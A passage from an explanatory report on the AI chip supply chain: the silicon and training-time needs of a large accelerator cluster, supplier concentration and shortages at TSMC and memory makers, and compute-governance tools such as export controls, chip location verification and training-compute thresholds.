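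The total is now 43,000 wafers, or 5.5 tonnes. Wafer makers also lose silicon to pot scrap, cropped crystal ends, saw cuts and grinding. If only a third of their polysilicon ends up in finished wafers, which is probably pessimistic, the cluster needs about 17 tonnes, or 0.05% of the 2025 forecast. The estimate leaves out general-purpose processors and network chips, but doubling it would raise the share to only 0.1%.

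### From chips to a training run

Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Assume that each accelerator has a peak speed of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and that 40% of this goes into useful arithmetic. The cluster would then need:

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 5 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 58 days

The other 60% is lost mainly to waiting for data and recovering from faults. Each Blackwell Ultra can exchange 1.8 terabytes a second with other accelerators, less than a quarter of what its own memory supplies. *Co-Fabric* (2026) argues that slow links between accelerators worsen the memory wall by limiting how quickly data reaches each processor.

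The peak speed matches that of one GPU in Nvidia's GB200. Nvidia's specifications list 10 × 10¹⁵ operations a second for two GPUs on 16-bit numbers, but that figure assumes "sparsity", a technique that skips some multiplications by zero. *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*, a set of technical notes, gives half that speed for ordinary, dense arithmetic, or 2.5 × 10¹⁵ per GPU. Using the advertised speed would wrongly shorten the estimated run to 29 days. Patel and Singh's slightly lower speed for the B200 gives 64 days.

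Training with less precise numbers can shorten the run. 8-bit arithmetic doubles Blackwell's speed, which would cut the time to 29 days at the same 40% use. For Rubin, Wccftech reports a training speed of 35 × 10¹⁵ operations a second with 4-bit numbers. A run entirely in that format would take about four days. This is a lower limit, because developers usually keep some steps in more precise formats, and a faster processor spends more time waiting for memory. Like Blackwell, Rubin has two dies near the maximum size, so a cluster can become much faster while using about the same amount of processor silicon.

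Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A run five times as large as Grok 4's would occupy the example cluster for 289 days in 16-bit arithmetic. Longer training runs account for about a third of the increase in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI. Developers can't extend runs indefinitely, so further growth will depend more on adding or improving accelerators.

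### Processing capacity is the scarce input

AI developers could outbid almost anyone for the polysilicon they need. The Semiconductor Industry Association puts American solar-grade polysilicon at $24 per kilogram and says chip-grade material can cost up to 30 times as much to produce. Even at 30 times the solar price, 17 tonnes would cost about $12 million, while the accelerators would cost $3 billion to $4 billion at Patel and Singh's price of $30,000 to $40,000 for a B200. A government that tried to stop the cluster by restricting polysilicon would have to cut off nearly all of the world's supply, and most other chip buyers would run short first.

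Processing those wafers is much harder. If 20 layers on each of the 7,000 processor wafers needed EUV, one machine printing 230 wafers an hour would have to run nonstop for 25 days to make the 140,000 exposures. Few companies own such a machine, and EUV printing is only a small part of a process that takes three or four months. Memory makers then have to supply 800,000 working stacks, and a packaging line has to join them to the processors without wasting many of either. The scarce input is therefore the capacity to turn silicon into working accelerators at a good yield, rather than the silicon.

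## Who makes what: production and market figures

At most stages of the chain, one country or a handful of companies make most of the supply. China makes most of the world's raw silicon, but a German and an American company supply most of the polysilicon for chips. TSMC and three memory makers provide most of the silicon in the leading accelerators, and in 2026 they could not keep up with orders. The published shares are hard to compare because some are based on tonnes and others on sales or factory capacity.

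### Shares at each stage

Research firms such as Counterpoint and TrendForce estimate market shares every quarter, mostly from company revenue. Lahiri's *What Is Going On with Taiwan Semiconductor Stock on Friday?* (2026) reports Counterpoint's market shares for foundries, and The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026) reports Counterpoint's shares for DRAM. The HBM shares come from EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026).

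| Stage | Leaders | Share | What it counts | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon metal | China | 87% | Tonnes produced, excluding the US | 2025 | Schnebele |
| Polysilicon, all grades | China | 94.7% | Production capacity | 2025 | Semiconductor Industry Association |
| Polysilicon for chips | Wacker (Germany), Hemlock (US) | About 75% together | Market share, unit not stated | 2025 | Semiconductor Industry Association |
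| Wafers | Six companies, including Shin-Etsu and Sumco (Japan) | 92% together | Market share, unit not stated | 2025 | Semiconductor Industry Association |
| EUV machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | Commercial sales | 2026 | Reuters |
| Foundry work, all nodes | TSMC (Taiwan) | 75% | Revenue | Q3 2026 | Lahiri |
| DRAM | Samsung, SK Hynix (South Korea), Micron (US), CXMT (China) | 38%, 29%, 21%, 9% | Revenue | Q3 2026 | The Korea Times |
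| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 50%, 33%, 18% | Revenue | Q2 2026 | EconoTimes |

The HBM shares add up to 101% because of rounding. For the remaining stages, a list of the main suppliers is more useful than a single percentage.

| Stage | Main suppliers | Why one percentage would mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Photoresist | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu, Fujifilm (Japan) | Total sales include older resists that can't replace EUV resist |
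| Other fab tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Each is strong in different tools, and a fab needs all of them |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence (US), Siemens (Germany) | Sales cover every kind of chip, not only advanced ones |
| Leading-edge foundry work | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel (US) well behind | The share depends on which node counts as leading-edge |
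| Advanced packaging | TSMC, with Intel as a rival | Companies often combine packaging with testing and other work |
| Accelerator design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon (US) | Google and Amazon mainly use their own accelerators, so much of their output has no sale price |

Economists often summarise a set of shares as an "effective number" of suppliers, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. Four companies with 25% each give exactly 4. For HBM the result is:

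1 ÷ (0.50² + 0.33² + 0.18²) ≈ 2.6

DRAM as a whole has about 3.6 effective suppliers. Lahiri lists five foundry companies, but TSMC's share is so large that the effective number is only 1.7.

### China's lead in raw silicon

China produced about 4.0 million of the 4.6 million tonnes of silicon metal made in 2025, according to Schnebele. The US Geological Survey leaves American production out of the total to protect company data, so China's true share is slightly lower than the 87% these figures imply. Schnebele also puts China's share of silicon materials production at "almost 80%", but that figure includes ferrosilicon, an alloy that goes mostly to steelmakers and iron foundries.

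This lead gives China little control over chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association's 2025 forecast puts chipmakers' polysilicon use at 33,500 tonnes. Even if each tonne required two tonnes of silicon metal, chipmakers would need only 67,000 tonnes of the metal, about half of Norway's output, and Brazil makes more than Norway. The United States already buys most of its imported silicon metal from Brazil, Canada and Norway, so a Chinese export ban would affect it mainly by raising world prices.

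A slower risk is that smelters outside China close. Their combined output, again excluding the American plants, fell by 14% in 2025, from about 687,000 to 590,000 tonnes, and in April Chinese silicon metal was at its cheapest since 2016. But one bad year is not evidence that China is forcing the others to close, because China's own output fell by 17% and Schnebele attributes the low prices to oversupply and weak demand.

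### Why chip polysilicon depends on solar panels

China also has nearly 95% of the world's polysilicon capacity, but almost all of it is for solar panels. According to the Semiconductor Industry Association, Chinese producers still lack the equipment and knowledge to make chip-grade material at scale. Wacker and Hemlock hold about three-quarters of the chip-grade market, and most of the rest belongs to Tokuyama and Sumco of Japan and OCI of South Korea.

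These producers also sell to the solar industry, which uses about 41 times as much polysilicon as chipmakers do. The association says they need those sales, especially in the United States, to keep their plants busy and spread their fixed costs. If a plant costs $300 million a year to own and staff, regardless of output, and makes only 10,000 tonnes of chip polysilicon, each kilogram has to cover $30 of that cost. Selling another 20,000 tonnes to solar companies would reduce that to $10.

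Chinese competition threatens the solar half of this business. The association, citing its members, says Chinese producers sell solar polysilicon for a fifth of the American price of $24 per kilogram, or $4.80. A rod reactor uses at least 60 kWh per kilogram, so at 8 cents per kWh the electricity alone would cost at least $4.80. Low-priced Chinese solar polysilicon could therefore weaken the supply of chip polysilicon, even if China made no chip polysilicon itself.

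Chipmakers could afford to replace the lost solar income, though. In the example, losing the solar customers adds $20 to each kilogram of polysilicon. If a third of the polysilicon ends up in finished wafers, a 300 mm wafer takes about 0.4 kg and would cost about $8 more, which is very little compared with the value of the AI processors on it. But a producer might shut down before its chip customers agree to pay, and a replacement would take years to build and qualify. The association also had reason to stress the threat, because some of its members make polysilicon and it was writing for a US trade investigation into polysilicon imports.

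### Customs codes and company headquarters

American customs data can't show how much chip polysilicon the country imports, because one code, 2804.61.00, covers all silicon that is at least 99.99% pure. Silicon at this limit (4N) can contain ten million times as much impurity as 11N material. The statistics therefore don't distinguish solar polysilicon from polysilicon for wafer makers, except perhaps by price.

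Wafer figures can be misleading because a company's nationality may not match the location of its plants. The Semiconductor Industry Association names five leading wafer makers, with headquarters in Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and Germany. All five also have plants in the United States, but the association says American plants can't meet domestic demand for advanced 300 mm wafers. SK Siltron's plant in Michigan makes silicon carbide wafers, which can't replace silicon ones.

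The world spends about $13.5 billion a year on silicon wafers. TSMC earned more than three times that in a single quarter of 2026. Wafers would therefore rank near the bottom of the supply chain's stages by sales, although no fab can run without them.

### Revenue, capacity and capability

Nominal capacity means little if the product fails customers' tests. The Semiconductor Industry Association says that 98% of China's polysilicon capacity is for solar material. If the other 2% were for chips, it would be about 1.9% of world capacity. Chips use 2.4% of the polysilicon the world consumes, so on paper China could then meet much of the world's chip demand, but the association judges that it can't do this at scale.

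A company's rank can also depend on the unit of measurement. YMTC, a Chinese maker of NAND flash (the memory in phones and solid-state drives), ranked third in the third quarter of 2026 by bits shipped, with 16% of the world total. ITHome's *Counterpoint：长江存储 NAND 闪存比特出货量位居第三，同比增长约 50%* (2026) reports that it ranked only fifth by revenue, with 13%, because it sells few of the more expensive drives used in servers.

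Foundry revenue is just as poor a guide to which chips a company can make. Samsung's foundry sales were $3.26 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and those of SMIC, China's largest foundry, were $3.01 billion, according to TrendForce figures in The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). SMIC is growing much faster and may soon take second place, but that would not make it the second-best source of AI processors. Samsung's recent orders include 2 nm chips and the base dies of HBM stacks, while Lahiri attributes SMIC's growth to Chinese demand and to orders moving away from foreign suppliers.

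The trackers' estimates also differ. For that quarter, Counterpoint gave Samsung 7% rather than TrendForce's 5.9%, according to UDN's *純晶圓代工 台積電連連稱霸！連續兩季拿下73%市占率* (2026). Their figures for TSMC were closer, at 73% and 72.5%. Both exclude the processors Intel makes for itself. They also measure share by revenue, so a foundry that raises its prices faster than its rivals gains share without making more chips.

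### "90% of advanced chips"

Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity for making logic chips below 10 nm in 2019, and South Korea had the other 8%, according to *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era* (2021), by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association. This is probably the source of the figure, often repeated in news reports, that Taiwan makes 90% of the world's advanced chips. The original figure measured factory capacity rather than sales, and it excluded memory chips.

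It is also out of date. *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, published by the same two organisations in 2024, gave Taiwan 69% and South Korea 31% for 2022, with the same 10 nm limit. Samsung was expanding in those years, but the change is so large that a different counting method may explain part of it.

Figures for "advanced" chips depend on the cutoff as much as on the date. TSMC defines "advanced" as 7 nm and below, and these processes brought in 79% of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026: 8% from 2 nm, 33% from 3 nm, 28% from 5 nm and 10% from 7 nm (Toyo Keizai, 2026). If "advanced" meant 3 nm and below, the total would be only 41%. But a stricter cutoff would probably raise TSMC's share of the world's advanced chips, because fewer rivals make chips at the smaller sizes.

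Including memory would change the answer more. South Korean companies earned about 83% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026. In the earlier example of a 100,000-accelerator cluster, memory uses about 28,000 of the 43,000 wafers, so by that count most of an AI accelerator's silicon doesn't come from Taiwan. TSMC's share also increasingly differs from Taiwan's, because TSMC now makes some Nvidia Blackwell chips in Arizona.

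In The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026), a market analyst at eToro made a stronger claim about TSMC's role in AI chips: "Every leading AI chip still runs through its factories." The remark isn't a count, and its accuracy depends on which chips are considered "leading". But it describes TSMC's importance to AI better than the 90% figure, because it is about the chips that AI developers need.

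### TSMC's full fabs

TSMC's share of foundry revenue rose from 64.4% in 2024 to 69.9% in 2025, according to TrendForce figures reported in Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026). AI accounts for most of TSMC's recent growth. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue was $46.7 billion, up 41% from a year earlier, and 68% of it came from high-performance computing, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. A year earlier, that category's share was 57%, according to Dünya's *TSMC kârda rekor kırdı*, and total revenue was $33.1 billion (TSMC, 2025). High-performance computing revenue therefore rose from about $19 billion to $32 billion, accounting for nearly all of the company's growth. The category also includes chips unrelated to AI, so these figures give only an upper limit on AI's share.

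The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that AI will take just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* (2026). Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD are all moving accelerators to 3 nm at about the same time. TSMC's 3 nm lines are already running at full capacity, so much of the extra capacity for AI has to be taken from other customers. SemiAnalysis calculates that a quarter of the 3 nm wafers now used for smartphones could make about 700,000 of Nvidia's Rubin accelerators. Phone makers are giving up some of their 3 nm capacity anyway, because expensive memory has reduced demand for phones.

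Maruccia reports in *TSMC struggles to meet surging AI chip demand amid data center boom* that TSMC has turned down requests from both Nvidia and Broadcom, which helps produce Google's accelerators. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors the company could meet only about a third of demand for its most advanced chips, according to the same article. Real demand is probably lower than this suggests, because customers competing for the same data-centre projects may each order enough chips for all of them. Wei made this point in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), saying that he believes each customer's forecast but that "all the truth together is not a truth". TSMC therefore checks the sites, buildings and server racks of AI data centres to make sure its chips will not sit in storage. Its records might be useful to a government that wanted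 to know where large clusters were being built.

In July TSMC raised its 2026 capital budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion. It plans to spend 70 to 80% of this on advanced processes and 10 to 20% on packaging, testing, mask making and other items. In October it raised its sales growth forecast to 44% but left the budget unchanged, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). It had spent $40.6 billion by the end of September, so reaching even the low end of the budget would require spending $19.4 billion in the last quarter, 40% more than it spent in the third.

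New investment takes a long time to produce chips because TSMC must first build and equip cleanrooms. SemiAnalysis expects the company to fall short of demand for at least two more years. It blames part of the shortage on TSMC's caution, since the company's capital spending did not pass its previous peak until 2025, although the AI boom began in late 2022. Lu Hsing-chih, a semiconductor analyst quoted by UDN, estimates that TSMC could still expand output in 2026 by raising the use of its existing fabs from about 84% of capacity to 96%. Those fabs will be full by the end of the year, so growth in 2027 has to come from new equipment, more productive lines or upgrades to older ones. Lu expects TSMC to spend about $93 billion in 2027, well above the $73.8 billion average forecast in a Bloomberg survey.

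### Memory prices and the competition for wafers

Memory is also in short supply, and prices have risen much faster than output. TrendForce estimates that DRAM makers' revenue was over $192.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 24.5% from the second (UDN, *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%*, 2026). Counterpoint's figures show DRAM revenue up 369% over a year, but shipments up only about 4% over the quarter (ITHome, *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元，同比大增 369% 实现超级周期*, 2026). NAND revenue rose 23% in the quarter while shipments rose 6% (Choi, *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record*, 2026), which implies that the average price rose by about 16%.

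HBM makes the shortage worse because it uses more silicon per bit than standard DRAM. SemiAnalysis estimates that it takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit, and that HBM4 could raise this to nearly four times. A memory maker therefore has to charge three or four times as much per bit for HBM to earn the same revenue from each wafer. In 2026, prices for standard DRAM rose faster than those for HBM, which made switching back to standard DRAM more attractive.

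AI developers need standard DRAM as well as HBM, so they are partly competing with themselves for memory makers' wafers. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps, rely heavily on general-purpose processors, which use standard DRAM. Counterpoint finds that AI data centres used to have about four GPUs for each general-purpose processor and now have about two. In Nvidia's newest racks, each of these processors has 1.5 terabytes of DRAM, nearly three times as much as in the previous generation. If memory makers moved more wafers to HBM, they would make less standard DRAM for the servers that work alongside the accelerators.

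The shortage will probably last, because the major memory makers' new fabs will not start production until 2028, according to Counterpoint. TrendForce says price caps in long-term agreements cover nearly half of all DRAM purchases. Large cloud companies negotiated many of these agreements, so a smaller AI developer may have to pay more for the memory that is left.

### Packaging and smaller parts

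Even a customer that has processors and HBM may have to wait for the packaging that connects them. Wei said in July that TSMC's tight packaging capacity was limiting its customers' growth. He welcomed Intel's competing method, EMIB-T, which connects dies with small silicon bridges, because customers who packaged their chips elsewhere could buy more wafers from TSMC. TSMC added packaging capacity in the third quarter, and in October Wei said that its own CoWoS method was still customers' first choice.

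The shortage also affects parts that rarely appear in accounts of the chip supply chain. According to Techzine, Broadcom has warned that lasers for optical connections are scarce and that makers of printed circuit boards in Taiwan and China are reaching their capacity limits. Circuit boards are much easier to make than processors, so their shortage should be quicker to fix, but until then it can delay a cluster just as a processor shortage can.

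### How quickly buyers can switch

HBM and foundry work each have a leading company and an established rival, but buyers have switched suppliers much faster in HBM. Kwon (2026) reports in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* that Samsung's share of HBM revenue rose from 21% to 33% between the first and second quarters of 2026. The investment firm Bernstein estimates that Samsung overtook SK Hynix in the third quarter, with $8.7 billion in HBM sales against $7.6 billion. Bernstein based its estimate on export statistics for the regions where the two companies make or package HBM, so the exact gap is uncertain.

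One reason for the change was a problem with the timing of data signals in SK Hynix's HBM4, which TrendForce reported in June. The problem delayed approval by SK Hynix's customer, pushed full production into the third quarter and led the company to move some capacity to standard DRAM. Samsung could take advantage of the delay because it had been shipping HBM4 since February.

Foundry customers have not moved to Samsung in the same way, even though TSMC's inability to meet demand gave them a strong reason to try Samsung. Samsung's foundry share fell from 9.4% in 2024 to 7.2% in 2025, according to TrendForce, and Counterpoint put it at about 6.4% in the third quarter of 2026. Counterpoint says Samsung still needs better yields on its 2 nm process to win more advanced orders.

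An accelerator designer can switch HBM suppliers more easily than foundries. HBM follows a published standard, so the designer can plan to use stacks from several companies, although each company's stacks still have to pass the designer's tests. A processor design is tied to one foundry's process. To move it to another foundry, the designer has to redo much of the layout, make test chips and wait for the new foundry to reach a good yield.

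Wei told investors that changing foundries takes about five years, including the time to prepare capacity. He has an interest in making a switch sound difficult, and a customer moving to a process that Samsung already runs might need less time. Still, losing one HBM maker would mainly leave accelerator companies short of capacity, while losing TSMC would also leave them with designs that no other foundry could make without changes.

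## The argument that a concentrated chip chain makes AI governable

Sastry and colleagues give the concentration of the chip chain as one of several reasons that compute can be used to govern AI. They also argue that frontier AI needs a great deal of compute, and that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable. Three of the same researchers, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, give a shorter version of the argument in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (2024) and warn that some things are better left ungoverned.

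### Why compute is easier to govern than data or talent

The compute used to train notable AI systems grew 350-million-fold in 13 years, doubling about every six months. Over the same period the price of computing halved only every two to two and a half years, which would explain a gain of between 37- and 90-fold. Developers got most of the rest by spending more on larger clusters. They had good reason to, because experiments show a regular relationship, called a scaling law, between a model's training compute (*C*) and its prediction error:

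error = *a* · *C*⁻ᵇ

The constants *a* and *b* come from measurement. If *b* were 0.05, ten times as much compute would reduce the error by about 11%, and halving the error would take about a million times the original amount. Scaling laws don't reliably predict which new abilities a lower error will bring, but a developer that wants the best general model has to buy compute on a scale few others can afford.

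Clusters of this size are hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues calculate that 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling and networking. The buildings can cover several football fields and need permits and a large power connection. Still, an owner could put a cluster underground or inside a factory, and a satellite image of a data centre doesn't show what its chips are doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that electricity use alone isn't enough to tell AI training from climate simulation, and that no published study gives the rate of false alarms.

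"Excludable" means the owner of a chip can keep others from using it. A developer has to possess or rent chips, and whoever holds the chips can disconnect a user. But once someone publishes an algorithm or a dataset, anyone can copy it at almost no cost. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the RSA encryption algorithm, which the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s.

Regulators can measure compute by counting chips and looking up their speed, but they have no comparable measure of a research team's talent. Verfassungsblog's *Compute and Antitrust* (2022) adds that compute is easier to redistribute than talent. A competition authority could order a company to give rivals access to its data centres, but employees transferred to a rival might resign.

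The small number of suppliers makes the other properties more useful. A regulator could trace most advanced chips through a few companies' order books, and a buyer those companies refuse has few alternatives. But this works only for a government that has authority over the companies or can persuade the governments that do. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Germany and the United States each have authority over different stages, so the argument also depends on diplomacy.

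Sastry and colleagues expect governments to also regulate how people use finished models, as they do with most products, but consider this insufficient. Running one copy of a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so regulators would struggle to find every copy, and thieves or foreign states might also obtain copies. Regulators have a better chance of noticing a dangerous model during training, when its developer needs thousands of chips in one place.

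### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

The first use of compute governance is visibility, or knowing who is developing advanced AI. Cloud companies could report their largest customers, and chip sellers could record every transfer in an international registry. Data-centre operators could provide some information about what customers are doing without reading their data. For example, internet traffic could help them distinguish clusters that serve users, which have constant traffic, from training clusters, which mostly read data stored on site.

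Allocation means changing who gets compute. Governments can subsidise it for university researchers or deny it to a rival country. A more ambitious proposal is a compute reserve, which would buy chips and hold some back when AI was advancing too fast for society to adapt. In one example, the reserve releases half of the chips buyers ordered and keeps the other half for at least six months.

Enforcement means stopping or punishing rule violations. Chips could have a built-in limit on how many other chips they can exchange data with at full speed, which would prevent owners from assembling them into a large cluster. They could also need a digital licence that a regulator renews remotely. The riskiest training runs might need cryptographic signatures from several parties before they could start, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them.

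The researchers disagree about which of these measures are desirable, and they call hardware enforcement highly speculative. Ansari rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. Cloud companies' billing records are available now, but a tamper-resistant meter on each chip still needs research. In one design, 10,000 small security circuits on each chip would track how much computing its licence allows. With up to 40,000 transistors per circuit, they would take up about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100, so they would fit. The difficulty is making them secure against an owner who has the chip in a laboratory. Ansari cites estimates of 18 months to four years to develop the meters, and another four years before enough chips in use have them.

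The H100 already counts its operations. But its owner can access the counters through the chip's firmware, so they are useful mainly with customers who are willing to cooperate.

### The comparison with uranium

Sastry and colleagues compare AI training to uranium enrichment. Mills turn mined uranium ore into a concentrate called yellowcake, which centrifuges enrich for power stations or weapons. Similarly, fabs turn raw materials into chips, which developers use to train models that can be useful or harmful. A chip corresponds roughly to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant.

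Inspectors pay most attention to enrichment because it determines a country's breakout time, the minimum time it needs to enrich enough uranium for one weapon. A similar figure for AI is the time a cluster needs to perform a given amount of training computation. The example cluster of 100,000 accelerators does about 10²⁰ useful operations a second, so it would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 28 hours and 10²⁶ in 12 days. An inspector who visited once a month could miss an entire training run, so inspectors would also need continuous records.

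Chips should be easier to control than nuclear goods in one respect, because EUV machines have only one manufacturer. The goods covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member governments coordinate their nuclear export rules, each have between 6 and 59.

The comparison fails in several other ways:

- Customs officers can detect uranium by its radiation, but chips emit none.
- Enriched uranium has few uses, while a capable model has many, so knowing that someone has trained one says less about their intentions.
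- A given amount of uranium can make only so many weapons. A chip can train one model after another, so counting chips gives a rate of production rather than a limit.
- A bomb design is of little use without the uranium, but a copy of a trained model's parameters (its weights) lets the recipient skip training altogether. The weights of a trillion-parameter model fit on a single portable drive.

The last difference is the most serious. Once someone has leaked or published a model's weights, others can run it without training it, and chip controls can only limit how many copies they run. Compute governance therefore depends on developers' computer security, which restrictions on chipmakers can't provide.

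The nuclear record is also mixed. Governments built the current system of nuclear controls over decades, often after crises, and North Korea still acquired weapons. The system does show that governments can track a sought-after technology around the world, but they may have much less time to build one for AI.

### Policy tools along the chain

The United States has gone furthest in using the chain, mainly through export controls aimed at China. The table gives the legal position in early December 2026.

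| Tool | Where it applies | What it requires | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool licences | Equipment makers | Permission to sell or service certain machines | US controls in force; the Match Act, which would extend them, is pending |
| Foundry customer checks | Foundries and packaging companies | Checks on who designed a chip and what it is for | US rule in force, tightened in November 2026 |
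| Chip export licences | Accelerator sellers | Permission to ship to certain countries or users | US controls in force; the AI Overwatch Act, which would tighten them, is pending |
| Chip registry | Makers, sellers and owners of accelerators | A record of every transfer | No international registry; proposal only |
| Location verification | Accelerators after export | Evidence that chips are where the buyer said they would be | Chip Security Act pending |
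| Data-centre checks and reporting | Data centres and their suppliers | Information on customers, or a licence to serve some of them | US licence rule in force; an earlier reporting order revoked |
| Training-compute threshold | AI developers | Extra duties for models trained with more than a set amount of compute | 10²⁵ FLOP in EU law; a US reporting order at 10²⁶ revoked |

The three acts are close to becoming law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include them in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it had not yet voted on this one.

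Under the Match Act, American officials would first negotiate with allied countries and then apply US controls directly to those countries' equipment makers. Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen (2026), in *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*, describe a bill meant to restrict both sales and maintenance of advanced tools. According to Eastland, negotiators have since softened the maintenance part, so that ASML and others would need US permission to service restricted machines but would not be banned outright. The US government would then decide case by case whether to block maintenance, which is one of its quickest ways to reduce a fab's output.

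The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months. An earlier House version would also give Congress 30 days to block certain export licences (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*).

Foundry checks happen before a chip is made. Under the US rule, a foundry has to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre accelerator unless it can show otherwise. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the November changes leave foundries and packaging companies fewer ways to overcome this presumption when the designer is not on an approved or authorised list. Few foundries can make such chips, so their checks cover a large share of supply. A dishonest designer could still hide behind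 a front company, so the foundry has to investigate who owns its customer.

### Checking where a chip is

Location verification is meant to show whether an exported chip stayed at the destination specified in its export licence. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a tracking or inventory mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft allows inspections, statements from the companies or location signals from the chip.

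A signal can give evidence of location because nothing travels faster than light. A server in a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the time this takes:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light covers 300 km in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 km away. A chip moved from Singapore to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. By delaying a reply, the owner can only make the chip seem further away. The test fails if the owner extracts the chip's key and answers from another machine, and it does not identify who is using the chip remotely.

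In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia staff told him privately, but not in writing, that the company could meet them. Nvidia's later actions are better evidence that it can. Eastland reports that Nvidia will require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to install software that can track where Nvidia's processors are.

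The wording of the Chip Security Act may matter more than the technology. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) notes that the March version allowed "periodic" inspections, which an operator could prepare for by moving chips, and gave the Commerce Department up to a year to introduce the requirement. Rehman has no legal training, and the final text may differ. That version would also let the department choose a single method, so the law could require anything from regular location signals to an occasional visit.

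### Data centres and training thresholds

A Chinese company can also use restricted chips by renting them in another country. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to prevent this. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, says the rule brings remote access into line with the existing limits on physical shipments. Suppliers now need a licence if they know a data centre will provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

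TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,840. The limit is therefore about 750 H100s, or 300 of the newer GPUs in Nvidia's GB200. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same H100 figure and attributes it to TechCrunch. At 40% of peak speed, 750 H100s would take about 13 months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and almost 11 years to reach 10²⁶. A customer below the limit could do useful research but could not train a model like Grok 4.

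The rule also requires suppliers to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who owns them, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that US-based companies are exempt there but must report monthly. These records would cover part of what an international registry is supposed to provide, although only the US government would hold them.

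The rule is less certain to survive a legal challenge. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to say that renting out computing capacity was not subject to its export rules, and had asked Congress for a new law to cover it. Kasanmascheff reports that the House has passed such a law, the Remote Access Security Act. Data centres that already serve affected customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

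Training thresholds apply to AI developers rather than chip suppliers. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. When Heim and colleagues wrote in March 2024, three or four models exceeded this threshold. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 50 times as much compute as the threshold, and the example cluster passes it in just over a day. Ansari cites a proposal to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ and review it regularly. The Act allows the threshold to be changed but has no formula for updating it automatically.

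In the United States, a 2023 executive order required developers to report very large computing clusters and training runs above 10²⁶ operations. The Trump administration revoked it in January 2025. The FRONTIER Act, a House proposal still in draft, would set federal safety standards for powerful models.

Training-compute thresholds rely on developers' own figures. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and the UK all lack an independent technical way to check these figures. A chip registry would help, because a regulator could compare the reported total with the most computation the developer's chips could have performed in the time available.

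### Why quartz and polysilicon are poor places to act

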